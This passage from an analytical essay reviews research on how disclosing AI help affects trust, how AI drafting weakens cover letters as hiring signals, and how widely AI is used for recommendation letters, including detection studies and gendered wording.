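Schilke and Reimann looked for the cause in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, in *Social Psychology Quarterly*. They think disclosure makes a person's way of working look unusual, which leads observers to doubt the person's authenticity and commitment to the job. They first asked 130 people about an acquaintance who screened job applicants with ChatGPT, and analysed the answers of the 76 who had concerns. Respondents wrote that she was "taking the easy route" or that relying on AI could seem insincere. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had already asked them whether she was doing her job properly and whether her actions were sincere.

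In the second study, an experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read the letter in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than those who saw no mention of AI (averages of 2.38 and 2.81, *d* = 0.46). The statistical analysis fit the researchers' prediction that the three doubts would each lead to the next and lower trust. But they measured these doubts and didn't vary them, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment can't establish that one causes the next.

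Zhu and Molnar's second experiment supports a simpler explanation. Participants who knew AI had written the message thought the sender had spent less time and mental effort on it, and that it reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Dolan reports that lower perceived mental effort and accuracy accounted for the whole penalty. On the evidential view, readers had been treating the message as a signal of the sender's effort, and they judged the sender less favorably when they learned it had taken little.

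A fall in trust doesn't show that a statement has become less reliable. The CDC experiment used the agency's real posts, which were made without AI as far as the researchers knew. Participants who saw the posts with an AI badge rated them 0.18 points out of 7 less credible than those who saw identical posts without one. They also learned less, with 17% lower odds of correctly answering a question about the content.

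It also doesn't follow that the readers were prejudiced, since Schwitzgebel's point about identical texts applies here too. Whether readers discount by the right amount depends on how often AI-written texts turn out to be true, and most of these experiments can't measure that. Alex and JT are fictional, so nobody can check whether Alex would have been a good nanny. An experiment could settle the question for references by giving committees real letters about former students, with and without disclosure, and comparing the committees' estimates with how the students did.

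Most participants were also judging a stranger on a single message. A committee member who has read a supervisor's letters for ten years, and knows how her earlier students turned out, has better evidence than a line disclosing AI use. The experiments can't show how much the disclosure penalty would shrink in that case, or whether a regular correspondent would feel more betrayed.

### Discovery, and what a signer gains by silence

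Zhu and Molnar, Sahebi and colleagues, and Nakano and colleagues told participants about the AI themselves instead of having the sender disclose it, so their results show how people react to knowing about the AI, not how they react to a signer who admits using it. Schilke and Reimann separated the two and found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. They conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that being upfront may still be the better policy.

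Whether it is better for the signer depends on how likely she is to be found out. Suppose that disclosing costs her an amount of trust *D*, that exposure would cost her *E*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. If she keeps quiet, she loses *pE* on average. Silence therefore pays when *pE* is less than *D*, or

*p* < *D* / *E*

Since exposure costs more than disclosure, a signer who is certain to be found out does better to disclose.

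The CDC experiment measured the loss of trust from disclosure and from exposure on the same scale. Another group of participants saw the posts without a badge, then learned of news reports that the agency had used AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. They rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower, out of 7, than participants who had known from the start. Long and colleagues also report that disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points. If that is the loss from early disclosure, exposure lowered trustworthiness by 0.68 points, and an agency that stays silent can expect a higher rating than one that discloses as long as the chance of exposure is below 26%.

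But they also write that early disclosure had no effect on the agency's credibility. Both statements can be true if the 0.18 is an average over all three groups that learned about AI, including the one that learned late. If the groups were the same size, early disclosure would then have lowered the agency's credibility by about 0.01 points and exposure by about 0.51, so silence would hardly ever be worth the risk.

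The ratio can be very different for other kinds of text. The last two rows of this table are based partly on assumptions. The third row is based on JT's work email and the assumption that a reader who discovers hidden AI help assumes the worst, that JT never looked at the text. The fourth is based on the loss Alex suffered and an invented figure for the loss from exposure, which is 50% larger.

| Case | Loss from disclosure | Loss from exposure | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
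|---|---|---|---|
| CDC posts, 0.18 as the cost of early disclosure | 0.18 | 0.68 | 26% |
| CDC posts, 0.18 as an average of three groups | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2–3% |
| Work email written with some AI help | 0.15 | 1.42 | 11% |
| Message entirely by AI (exposure figure invented) | 1.37 | 2.06 | 67% |

A signer who has checked and reworked an AI draft has the least to gain from hiding the help. Disclosing it does her little harm, and if she hides it, a reader who finds out can't tell her from someone who signed without reading. Silence benefits a signer most when she sends an apology straight from the chatbot, which is also when it misleads the recipient most.

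The calculation leaves out who bears each loss. When a supervisor discloses, her student bears part of the penalty, because the committee sees the disclosure before it decides. If she keeps quiet and someone exposes her a year later, the student already has the place and only her own reputation suffers. A supervisor who cares about her student therefore has more reason to keep quiet than the calculation shows.

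An institution can change the incentive by punishing concealment. If it catches one hidden user in ten in the table's last case, the punishment would have to impose a further loss 8.5 times as large as the signer's loss from disclosing to make disclosure the better choice. Schilke and Reimann warn that without robust enforcement, a duty to disclose mainly burdens those who comply.

The other way is to reduce the penalty for disclosure. If Schilke and Reimann are right that the penalty arises because AI seems unusual, it should weaken as AI becomes ordinary in office work. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, on a similar penalty in creative writing, leaves open whether the penalty will persist, diminish or reverse. It may last longest for apologies and letters of thanks, where Nakano's readers objected less to the novelty of AI than to the absence of the person who was supposed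 to be writing.

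## Hiring data on cheap writing and staked reputation

Unlike participants in most disclosure experiments, employers who hire based on a letter bear the consequences of their mistakes, so their choices are better evidence of what the letter was worth. Most of the hiring data concern cover letters, which applicants write about themselves. Both cover letters and references used to take effort to write, but a referee also risks their own reputation by vouching for someone else.

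### Why effort can carry information

Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in 1973, and economists have mostly applied it to education. A signal can work even if the act that sends it is useless in itself, as long as that act is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose a strong worker is worth $200 to an employer and an ordinary one $100 (the figures are invented). Suppose also that 30% of applicants are strong and that employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a carefully tailored letter takes $40 worth of a strong worker's time, because she quickly sees what the job needs, and $120 worth of an ordinary worker's. If employers assume that everyone who sends such a letter is strong and everyone else is ordinary, sending one raises a worker's pay by $100. A strong worker then gains $60 overall, while an ordinary worker would lose $20. Only strong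 workers write the letter, so employers are right to trust it.

An AI tool then lowers both costs in the same proportion.

| Cost of the letter to a strong worker | Cost to an ordinary worker | Ordinary workers who send one | Chance that a sender is strong | Pay with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $120 | None | 100% | $200 |
| $20 | $60 | 2 in 7 | 60% | $160 |
| $10 or less | $30 or less | All | 30% | $130 |

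When the cost of writing halves, ordinary workers would gain $40 by writing a letter if employers kept trusting it, so some start. Employers notice and pay less for the letter, until it brings in $160 and ordinary workers no longer gain by writing one. At a quarter of the original cost, everyone writes a letter and it is worthless as evidence, even though it still costs strong workers only a third as much to write. Employers could respond by asking for a letter four times as long, but once writing costs nothing, no length will make the letter useful as evidence.

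Workers as a group gain from this because nobody spends time on letters any more. The example hides the harm because its employers hire every applicant at a fair average wage, whereas a real employer usually has to choose one.

### What employers did on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers hire people for short remote jobs, and applicants submit a price and a short written proposal. "Employers are receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes," the economist Anaïs Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyses 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

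They had a language model score the proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job details and understood the job's goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English, and counted half as much. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the submission of the proposal, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

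| Finding | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 | Observed |
| Link between time spent and tailoring | Positive | Negative for proposals from the site's own AI tool | Observed |
| Link between tailoring and finishing the job with five stars | Positive | None detectable | Observed |
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | Baseline | 19% less often if writing carried no information | Simulated |
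| Hiring of the least able fifth | Baseline | 14% more often if writing carried no information | Simulated |

Before ChatGPT, employers favoured proposals tailored to the job, while the general quality of the writing had no detectable effect on whom they hired. They knew almost none of the applicants, and a tailored proposal suggested that its writer would take trouble over the work. This was a reasonable inference, because workers who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. That remained true after ChatGPT, but employers could no longer tell from the text how long a worker had spent on it. The rating results cover only workers who were hired, so they don't show how the other applicants would have done.

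The last two rows come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert used bids and effort from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and cost of doing the job, then simulated the market with workers choosing only a price. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so when employers relied more on price, weaker workers won more often. Average winning bids fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for the weaker workers they hired. A doctoral committee would get no such compensation, because it usually pays a weak student the same stipend as a strong one.

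*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the site's AI tool, which appeared without warning in April 2023 and wrote a cover letter for a specific job in one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with workers who had no access. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and the workers who gained most from access were those who had tailored their letters least before. Workers sent over three-quarters of the drafts within a minute.

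After the launch, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. The 36% drop resembles the pooling effect on honest writers in the worked example, though some workers who wrote without the tool may have used ChatGPT. Zhu and Molnar's participants hardly suspected AI until someone mentioned it, whereas these employers gave tailoring less weight within a month. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch reduced that weight by about half, and the others by just over a quarter.

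Employers turned instead to the worker's record. The site computes a reputation score from past jobs and reviews, and the link between this score and callbacks grew by 22%. Wages and the shares of jobs filled and completed did not noticeably change. Cui and colleagues take the stronger link as a sign that work histories partly replaced the letters, and warn that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

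Their stable totals are consistent with the simulation, since employers can fill just as many jobs with less able people, but they don't confirm it. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else employers could see about a worker, reputation included, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, past reviews are a poor replacement for a good letter. But that estimate depends on their model. The jobs in both studies were also short, and the workers' records were unusually easy to consult, whereas a first-time applicant for a doctoral place has no such record.

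### Better letters and the choice of candidate

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues could decide who used AI, which the researchers studying Freelancer.com couldn't. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, and let some of them use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know that some students had been allowed to use it, rated the letters written with ChatGPT 0.22 standard deviations better on average, a difference that was only weakly significant. The improvement was largest for the weakest letters.

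The recruiters were no more likely to want to interview these students. ChatGPT had improved the openings and closings, but the recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT removed over a third of the grammatical errors but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The students had asked it for help expressing their motivation, but this had little effect. They used the free version available in spring 2024, so a current model might do better, though a student would still have to tell it why they wanted the job.

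The researchers then showed 12 of the letters to 401 other recruiters. Those who had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time. When recruiters knew for certain, they didn't mark the AI-assisted letters down, but they rated the best unassisted letters higher and were more willing to interview their writers, although there were only two such letters. In the CDC experiment, a badge denying the use of AI had no clear effect. The recruiters, however, already believed that 61% of applicants used AI, and they learned the truth from researchers rather than from applicants with an interest in the answer.

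The finding that AI worsens matching comes from a model of the labour market, not from mismatches observed in either experiment. Abbas Nejad and colleagues fitted the model partly to their results, and the loss of efficiency in it is at most 0.8%.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) directly measured evaluators' mistakes. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and employers and investors estimated their expertise, which the researchers already knew. When the writers had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%, and their interest in costlier evidence, such as background checks, rose by 6–9%.

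Their model explains when AI should have the opposite effect. The quality of a pitch, *s*, is

*s* = *a* + *e* + *g* + *ε*

where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *g* is the boost this person gets from AI and *ε* is noise. If the boost has nothing to do with expertise, it acts as more noise. If experts gain enough more than others, pitches spread further apart and become easier to judge. Suppose expertise and noise have the same variance and the boost has twice as much. The correlation between expertise and boost then has to exceed about 0.44 before AI makes judgements more accurate.

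Among people from non-English-speaking countries, experts did gain significantly more than others, and evaluators judged them more accurately. This supports the case of the second supervisor, who writes in halting English.

### Reputation in place of effort

Referees can stake their reputation on an applicant in a way that the applicant can't. In a 2026 column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler argues that AI has destroyed the value of cover letters but not of recommendations. Recommendations were never hard to write, and their value comes from the referee's willingness to send one. If Kessler recommended an unsuitable candidate, the firm would soon learn this and ignore his future recommendations. He would risk the same reputation by sending an AI-drafted letter, so he concludes that such a letter is worth as much as recommendations were before AI.

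This is close to Maitra and Nolan's staking view. In Spence's terms, a referee risks more of their reputation by vouching for a weak candidate than for a strong one, and AI doesn't change that difference.

Kessler also cites a working paper as showing that employers relied more on recommendations once applicants had AI write their cover letters. If this is Cui and colleagues' paper, the description is imprecise, because employers there came to rely more on a score based on past jobs and clients' reviews. A client who leaves five stars after a job isn't vouching for the worker to the next employer, and has little to lose if that employer is disappointed.

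Kessler's field experiment with Sara Heller, run before ChatGPT, is more useful evidence because software wrote the letters. In *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, Heller and Kessler (2021) worked with New York City's summer jobs programme for people aged 14 to 24. They emailed supervisors a survey asking them to rate each young worker overall and to say whether they would answer questions that would be turned into a letter. Willing supervisors then rated qualities such as communication, reliability and initiative.

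The software turned each good rating into a sentence. If a supervisor chose "Very effective" for communication, the letter described the young person as a very effective communicator. If the supervisor chose "Somewhat effective" or "Not effective", the letter didn't mention communication. The software produced a letter only if there was enough praise to fill two paragraphs. Each letter was on the city department's letterhead and gave the supervisor's name and workplace, and 97% included contact details so that employers could follow up.

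A short note at the foot of the page described the pilot programme, so employers who read it knew that the letter came from an organised scheme. The researchers didn't vary the note, so they couldn't measure its effect. An employer who had seen several of these letters could also have learned to draw conclusions from what they left out, as the reader of Grice's letter about Mr X did.

The researchers randomly made some of the 43,409 participants in the main sample eligible for letters, and sent letters to 8,780 of them. Receiving a letter raised the chance of having a job in the following year by 3 percentage points, from about 70%, and raised earnings over four years by 4.9%, or $1,349. The letters don't seem to have made people more confident or more eager to look for work. When the researchers advertised a job of their own, eligible young people were no more likely to apply than the others,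 but 16.5% of eligible applicants attached a letter, compared with 4.5% of the other applicants.

Employers also seem to have responded to what the letters contained. The supervisors' ratings predicted later earnings even among people who received no letter, and only highly rated workers had lasting gains from receiving one. Formulaic sentences from a machine can therefore be good evidence if someone who knows the candidate has chosen what they assert. Every sentence this software wrote corresponded to a supervisor's answer, so it could not invent details.

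The experiment gives less support to Kessler's explanation. A shop manager who answered the survey didn't choose which employers would see the letter, and might never deal with them. The letter carried the manager's name and usually a telephone number, which put some reputation at stake, but a disappointed employer couldn't easily punish the manager. The letters may have worked mainly because the supervisors had watched these people work for six weeks and had little reason to flatter them, because the survey came from researchers and no anxious student was waiting for the result. That fits the evidential view at least as well as staked reputation.

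### When a signature is worth something

Kessler's argument assumes that the referee and the recipient deal with each other repeatedly. It fits a professor who sends students to the same few firms every year. A supervisor who writes to a distant committee once in ten years loses little if the committee stops trusting her. On Freelancer.com, where few employers hire repeatedly, no such relationship would have time to form.

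The recipient also has to be able to trace a bad outcome back to the letter. A firm may learn within months that a new analyst is hopeless, but a doctoral programme may need years to find out that a student is struggling, and may then blame the project or the new supervisor. The programme never learns how rejected candidates would have done, so a referee who undersells good students won't be found out.

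Finally, the referee has to refuse some requests. If she writes for everyone who asks, her signature is evidence only that somebody asked. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that 30% of the candidates who ask for letters are strong, and that referees agree to write for 90% of the strong candidates and 30% of the ordinary ones. A letter's arrival alone then raises the chance that its subject is strong from 30% to 56%. If referees start agreeing to write for 95% of the strong and 60% of the ordinary, it raises the chance only to 40%. The committee may not notice the change, because it never sees the refusals.

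Cheaper drafting could have this effect even though it leaves the referee's reputation at stake. Let *b* be what helping the student is worth to her, *w* the cost of writing, *q* the chance that a bad recommendation comes back to her, and *L* what she would then lose. If recommending a strong student carries no risk, she writes for a strong one when *b* > *w* and for an ordinary one when

*b* > *w* + *qL*

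Suppose a recommender values helping a student at three hours of her time, and a letter takes two hours to write. Vouching for an ordinary student also carries a 10% chance that she is found out and loses influence worth 20 hours to her, an average loss of two hours. She writes for a strong student, because the benefit exceeds the writing time, but refuses an ordinary one, because the writing and the risk together come to four hours. If an AI assistant cuts the writing to a few minutes, the total for the ordinary student falls to about two hours, and she agrees to write for both. But if she deals with the same committee every year and the chance of being found out is 50%, the average loss is ten hours, and she still refuses the ordinary student.

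So Kessler is right where the risk to reputation alone is enough to make a referee refuse. Elsewhere, the tedium of writing also led some referees to refuse, although it was equally tedious for every student. Removing that tedium also has a benefit. A busy referee who would spend only an hour helping a strong student would have turned her down when a letter took longer, and now has no reason to.

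Hiring data can't show how often each of these things happens, because they record applications, not the requests that referees declined. They do suggest that referees will face more requests. The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, although AI may not explain the whole increase. People who apply to more places will need more references if those places ask for them.

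In Heller and Kessler's study, supervisors could produce a letter in a few clicks, but only about 40% of the eligible young people in the main sample got one. Many of the others had a supervisor who never rated them. If supervisors rated eligible people as often as they rated the whole sample (69%), roughly three in five of those they rated received a letter. Supervisors could decline to provide a letter, and the software also withheld one when there was too little praise to fill it. An AI assistant may turn two lukewarm facts into a full page, so a supervisor who uses one has to decide for herself when to withhold a letter.

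## Recommendation letters: value, use and detection

How much readers could lose from AI drafting depends on how informative recommendation letters were before it. Researchers who compared letters with students' later results mostly found that the letters contained little useful information.

### What letters predicted before AI

*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) pooled the existing studies of college, graduate and medical students. Students with stronger letters generally did better on measures such as grades and performance ratings, but the correlations were weak. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a psychologist's account of the paper, adds that letters contributed little once a committee had grades and test scores. They helped somewhat in predicting which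 graduate students would finish their degrees, perhaps because finishing depends heavily on motivation. These findings rest on few studies, usually five or six per analysis and never more than 16.

Researchers often call a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 weak. If letters and later performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2, a student whose letter is in the top half has a 56% chance of finishing in the top half of the class, compared with 50% by chance. In the worked example, the correlation between a warm letter and a strong candidate was 0.46 before AI and 0.21 once every referee used it. Real letters may therefore have been about as uninformative before ChatGPT as the letters in the example were after every referee used AI. If so, committees have less to lose than the example suggests.

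But such studies probably understate what letters are worth, because researchers can usually follow only the students a school admitted. If the committee has already turned away most applicants with poor letters, the remaining letters look much alike.

Inflated praise is one likely reason for the weak correlations. Candidates seldom request letters from people who dislike them, as NeoAcademic points out, and many referees decline if they could write only a weak letter. The referee's personality may also affect a letter's content more than the candidate's ability does.

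In *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?*, DeZee, Magee and colleagues (2014) compared the application letters of two groups of students at an American military medical school. From each of three graduating classes, they took 27 students elected to an honour society and the 27 with the lowest grades. Blinded coders then reviewed the letters. Very few features differed between the two groups. Honour students were more likely to have a letter that rated them "the best" among their peers, or one from an employer or supervisor. Students with the lowest grades were more likely to have a letter with a comment that wasn't positive.

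The little information a recommendation letter contains may be in one or two phrases where the referee departs from the usual praise. An AI assistant that softens a reservation, or calls a good student the best in years, changes only a few words but may remove most of that information.

Who signs a letter also matters. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied admissions to economics PhD programmes from 2013 to 2019. Referees who wrote several letters had more influence than those who wrote one, and their evaluations were more informative. Kessler's argument about reputation would predict this, since these referees deal with committees repeatedly. They may also have more students to compare.

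### How many referees use AI

*Teachers Use This High Tech Hack to Knock Out Recommendation Letters* (Klein, 2024) reports a survey of American high-school teachers by the research organisation foundry10, in which 130 had used AI to help with recommendation letters and 267 had not. About half of those who had used it wanted to make the task less stressful. Among those who had not, about half feared that their letters would lose the personal touch, and just over 40% had ethical doubts about passing off partly machine-written work as their own.

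The teachers thought it less ethical for students to use AI on application essays than for teachers to use it on letters. They reasoned that the essay has to show that the student can write, whereas nobody is assessing the teacher. That is true, but a committee may have been using the teacher's choice of words to learn about the student.

The foundry10 data date from spring 2024, and one of the survey's authors told Coffey for *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) that the share had probably risen since. Doctors gave similar answers. Farkhondehpour and Begur surveyed 47 hospital physicians at one academic institution for *Hospitalist Perceptions and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*. They found that 36% had used AI for a letter at least once in the previous two years, mainly to edit or to help with part of a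 draft, and 40% reported no use.

Both surveys count people rather than letters, so a teacher who tried AI once counts the same as Richard Tench, a school counsellor in West Virginia who told Coffey that he writes 120 to 150 letters a year and sometimes uses AI to strengthen them. Surveys also depend on people's willingness to admit to using AI. A conference speaker writing for Edutopia in 2025 recalls that a roomful of counsellors and educators was quiet when asked about their experience of using AI for recommendations.

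Application files don't have this problem. Mangold and Ream (2024) wrote that nobody had yet studied how often letters for professional schools were generated by AI. In *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025) then used the detector Originality.ai to check the files of applicants interviewed by one American surgical training programme.

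| Application cycle | Letters flagged | Applicants' personal statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 13 of 231 (5.6%) | 43 of 66 (65%) |
| 2023–24 | 9 of 179 (5.0%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| 2024–25 | 44 of 250 (17.6%) | 30 of 69 (43%) |

Most documents from the first cycle must be older than ChatGPT, released in November 2022, so the 13 letters flagged in that cycle were probably nearly all false alarms. If the detector's false alarm rate stayed the same, about 12 of the 44 letters it flagged in 2024–25 were also human work. The other 32 make up 13% of that cycle's letters, and the true share is higher if the detector missed some.

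Hawthorne and colleagues counted a document as AI-influenced unless the detector was completely certain that a human wrote it. This method flagged 65% of personal statements in a cycle when hardly any applicant could have used ChatGPT. The figures for personal statements therefore probably have little to do with AI, though Hawthorne and colleagues suggest that applicants may since have grown more careful about using it. The rise for letters is more believable, because their false-alarm rate was low and hardly changed between the first two cycles.

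Use has probably grown since, because some schools now have AI drafting in the software they already use for college applications. In *Naviance PowerUp* (2025), PowerSchool presented letter-writing features for teachers and counsellors on Naviance, its college-planning platform. According to its short guide, *Naviance AI Powered Letter of Recommendation*, the teacher selects "Compose", reviews a draft that the AI has made from existing student data, edits it and submits it. The teacher need not add any observations. The guide lists incomplete student profiles among the problems the tool addresses, although having little information about a student is normally a reason to write less.

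MrHonner, a teacher who came across the button, writes in *AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation* that he spends around 100 hours a year on about 30 letters. He asks how colleges could value what he has to say if they will accept an "averaged-out narrative" instead. He continues to write his own letters in case they still give his students an edge.

### How medical faculty draft with AI

*AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), gives the most detailed account of how faculty write these letters. Residency is the hospital training that American doctors begin after medical school, and some faculty members write dozens of letters for it each year. Before AI, they usually started from an old letter, changed the name and details, and added some observations about the new student. By their own account, the results tended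 to read like form letters.

Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who runs a critical care course at Emory University, used to write her letters the way she wrote her intensive-care notes, in bullet points with little punctuation, and her husband polished them. Now she has Microsoft Copilot turn her notes for each letter into paragraphs, which she edits before submitting the letter. The AAMC describes this as using AI as an editor, but on the scale of five kinds of help it is closer to drafting from the signer's own notes.

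Ronald Rodriguez, a urologist in San Antonio, uses the tool for more of the work. He enters, in no particular order, how long a student worked with him, on what project, and what the student is like. He gets a draft in about 30 seconds, asks for several rounds of revisions, and edits the last one himself. He adds names and other identifying details only in that final edit, because he doesn't trust public AI tools with student data. Some universities have arranged private systems for the same reason.

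In both cases the letter starts from what the signer saw, and the signer reads it before it goes out. Dana Dunleavy of the AAMC asks writers to include relevant things they have observed instead of having AI summarise a student's online profile.

But the notes can still lack detail. In his sample, Rodriguez calls the student kind, compassionate, hard-working and very intelligent, and credits him with insights that few people at his level would have, but doesn't say what they were. A tool that turns this into a page can only repeat the praise at greater length or invent an example. If Rodriguez uses some of the time he saves to describe one of the insights, the letter will be better evidence than his old template.

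### Can readers tell?

In *Brain versus bot* (2023), Preiksaitis, Nash and colleagues ran the best-known detection test, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They turned the files of four real candidates for promotion to associate professor into anonymous lists of achievements. Two experienced referees each wrote a letter for every candidate. Two junior colleagues who had never written such a letter each produced one for every candidate with ChatGPT, adding no words of their own. Thirty-two academic physicians each read eight of the 16 letters and guessed whether ChatGPT had written each one.

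Readers correctly judged whether a letter was written by AI 59.4% of the time. Those who had seen more than 100 letters in their careers did no better, nor did those who felt surer of their answers. Two detectors of the time, GPTZero and OpenAI's own classifier, failed to identify any of the eight AI letters. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, so the detector result is out of date.

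The physicians' task was also harder than identifying AI-written letters in practice, because the human referees had never met the candidates. They worked from the same lists as ChatGPT and had no anecdotes to tell.

On a five-point scale of quality, the physicians gave an average of 2.49 to letters they believed a person had written and 1.72 to those they believed AI had written. The letters' true origin made no significant difference. This looks like another disclosure penalty, but the physicians rated each letter's quality and judged its origin together, so some may have disliked a letter first and then concluded that AI wrote it.

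Such guesses can hurt students whose referees never used AI. In *Digital Signature* (Morgan 2025), an essay for the American Orthopaedic Association, the department chair Jonathan Braman says he will hold an AI letter against its writer and "unfortunately, probably against the student". If 13% of letters are AI-written, as in the corrected count for 2024–25, and a chair correctly identifies AI and human letters alike 59.4% of the time, only 18% of the letters the chair takes for AI would be AI-written. Braman might not mind these errors, since he objects equally to lazy writing by humans, but students could be penalised for letters they didn't write.

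Software does better than this but still makes too many mistakes to be used to judge an individual applicant. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) ran GPTZero on 6,000 essays, using applicants from before AI tools were widely available as a baseline. They found a significant increase in AI use by 2023–24 and no sign that it helped applicants get in. They recommend against using detectors on individual applications during a live admissions cycle.

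### What drafting does to the content

Readers can lose information without suspecting AI. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) studied seven applicants whom a West Virginia family medicine residency had chosen to interview. They collected two real letters for each applicant and had ChatGPT write a third from the qualifications in the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the letters from 1 to 5. The researchers then split the applicants by the score the programme had given them before interview.

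| Applicants | Average rating of the human letters | Average rating of the ChatGPT letters |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pre-interview scores | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| Lower pre-interview scores | 2.85 | 4.17 |

Snedegar had hoped to show that AI couldn't write better letters than he could, but he told the AAMC that he "failed miserably". The human letters were still more useful to a committee choosing between applicants, though, because they were better for the stronger applicants, while the ChatGPT letters were equally good for both groups. The paper also allows for an interpretation more favorable to AI, that it made up for weak letters that had undersold some applicants.

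This is a pilot study with only seven applicants, and the faculty members rated the letters, not the applicants. The AI letters contained nothing from anyone who had worked with the applicants, so the result applies to a referee who pastes in a student's own material, or to a teacher who clicks "Compose" and adds nothing. It doesn't show how the letters would have fared if the tool had used a referee's notes. Heller and Kessler's software-built letters, which were based on supervisors' ratings, did give employers some information.

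Morgan writes that surgeons expect to lose cues they have learned to look for in letters, such as the choice between "excellent" and "outstanding", a lack of anecdotes, and a ranking based on years of supervising others. To him, AI letters seem to lack this "hallway vocabulary", by which readers recognize the writer as a peer. He reports an impression and gives no counts, and a referee could type "outstanding" into the notes and insist on keeping it. Morgan imagines that referees will eventually state in their strongest letters that they wrote them themselves.

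Text analysis supports part of this. For *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024), research assistants used ChatGPT to generate 1,400 letters in 2023. Each request gave only a name and a purpose, such as a research position or an award for kind colleagues. ChatGPT wrote a letter every time, so any achievements it described were invented. The researchers had planned to compare how positive the letters were, but couldn't because nearly all of them got the same near-maximum score. The letters also lacked reservations, one of the few features that predicted anything at the military medical school.

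### Gendered wording

The names in that experiment came from lists of the 100 most popular for American men and women over the past century. The prompts gave ChatGPT no other information about the candidates, so any consistent difference between the two sets of letters came from the name. Under five of the six prompts, letters for women's names referred more to other people, and under four they used more words about getting along with others or words that raise doubts. Which set used more language of achievement depended on the prompt. An earlier analysis by Wan and colleagues, summarised in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), found a simpler pattern, in which letters more often described women as "kind" and men as "expert".

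Human referees have similar habits, though studies differ on how strong they are. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a review of research on doctors' training, cites one analysis of letters that found no significant differences by gender or race and another that found men and women were described differently. On the evidential view, such differences are unfair and also make a letter less reliable as evidence, because a committee may take "kind" as the referee's considered judgement when the word may reflect only the candidate's gender.

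An assistant could in principle even out the differences in wording between letters for men and women, but it may do so by describing everyone in the same terms. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on essays about people's future careers, a prompt that told the model to follow stereotypes produced stereotypically female occupations in 93.5% of the essays about women. A neutral prompt removed most of the difference between the sexes, but it did so by giving women as well as men the occupations and assertive language usually associated with men. Letters written this way would be fairer, but a committee would learn no more about the individual from them.

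Removing gender from a finished letter is also difficult. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, took 8,992 letters to an American anaesthesiology residency, replaced names with placeholders, made every pronoun and title female, and trained language models to guess the applicant's gender. The models were right up to 68% of the time, about as often as a program that always guessed "male" would have been, since 69% of the letters were about men. The words the models relied on are better evidence that gender cues remained. For example, "emotional" and "humanitarian" were typical of letters about women. When the researchers removed the words most predictive of gender, accuracy fell by at most 5.5 percentage points.

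### The missing measurement

None of this research measures whether AI-drafted letters predict performance less well than other letters. Surveys count the people who admit to using AI, detectors estimate how many letters contain AI-written prose, and text analysis shows how the wording differs. To measure any loss in predictive value, researchers would have to track how candidates later perform, as the studies Kuncel and colleagues drew on did, and compare the two kinds of letter.

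Testing whether AI drafting makes letters less predictive would take many candidates. If ordinary letters correlated with later performance at 0.2 and AI drafting halved this to 0.1, a study would need about 1,500 candidates with AI-drafted letters and another 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. It would need more if a detector misclassified some of the letters. The surgical programme that Hawthorne and colleagues studied interviewed 69 applicants in its latest cycle, so the study would need pooled files from many programmes.

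## Court cases on AI-drafted statements

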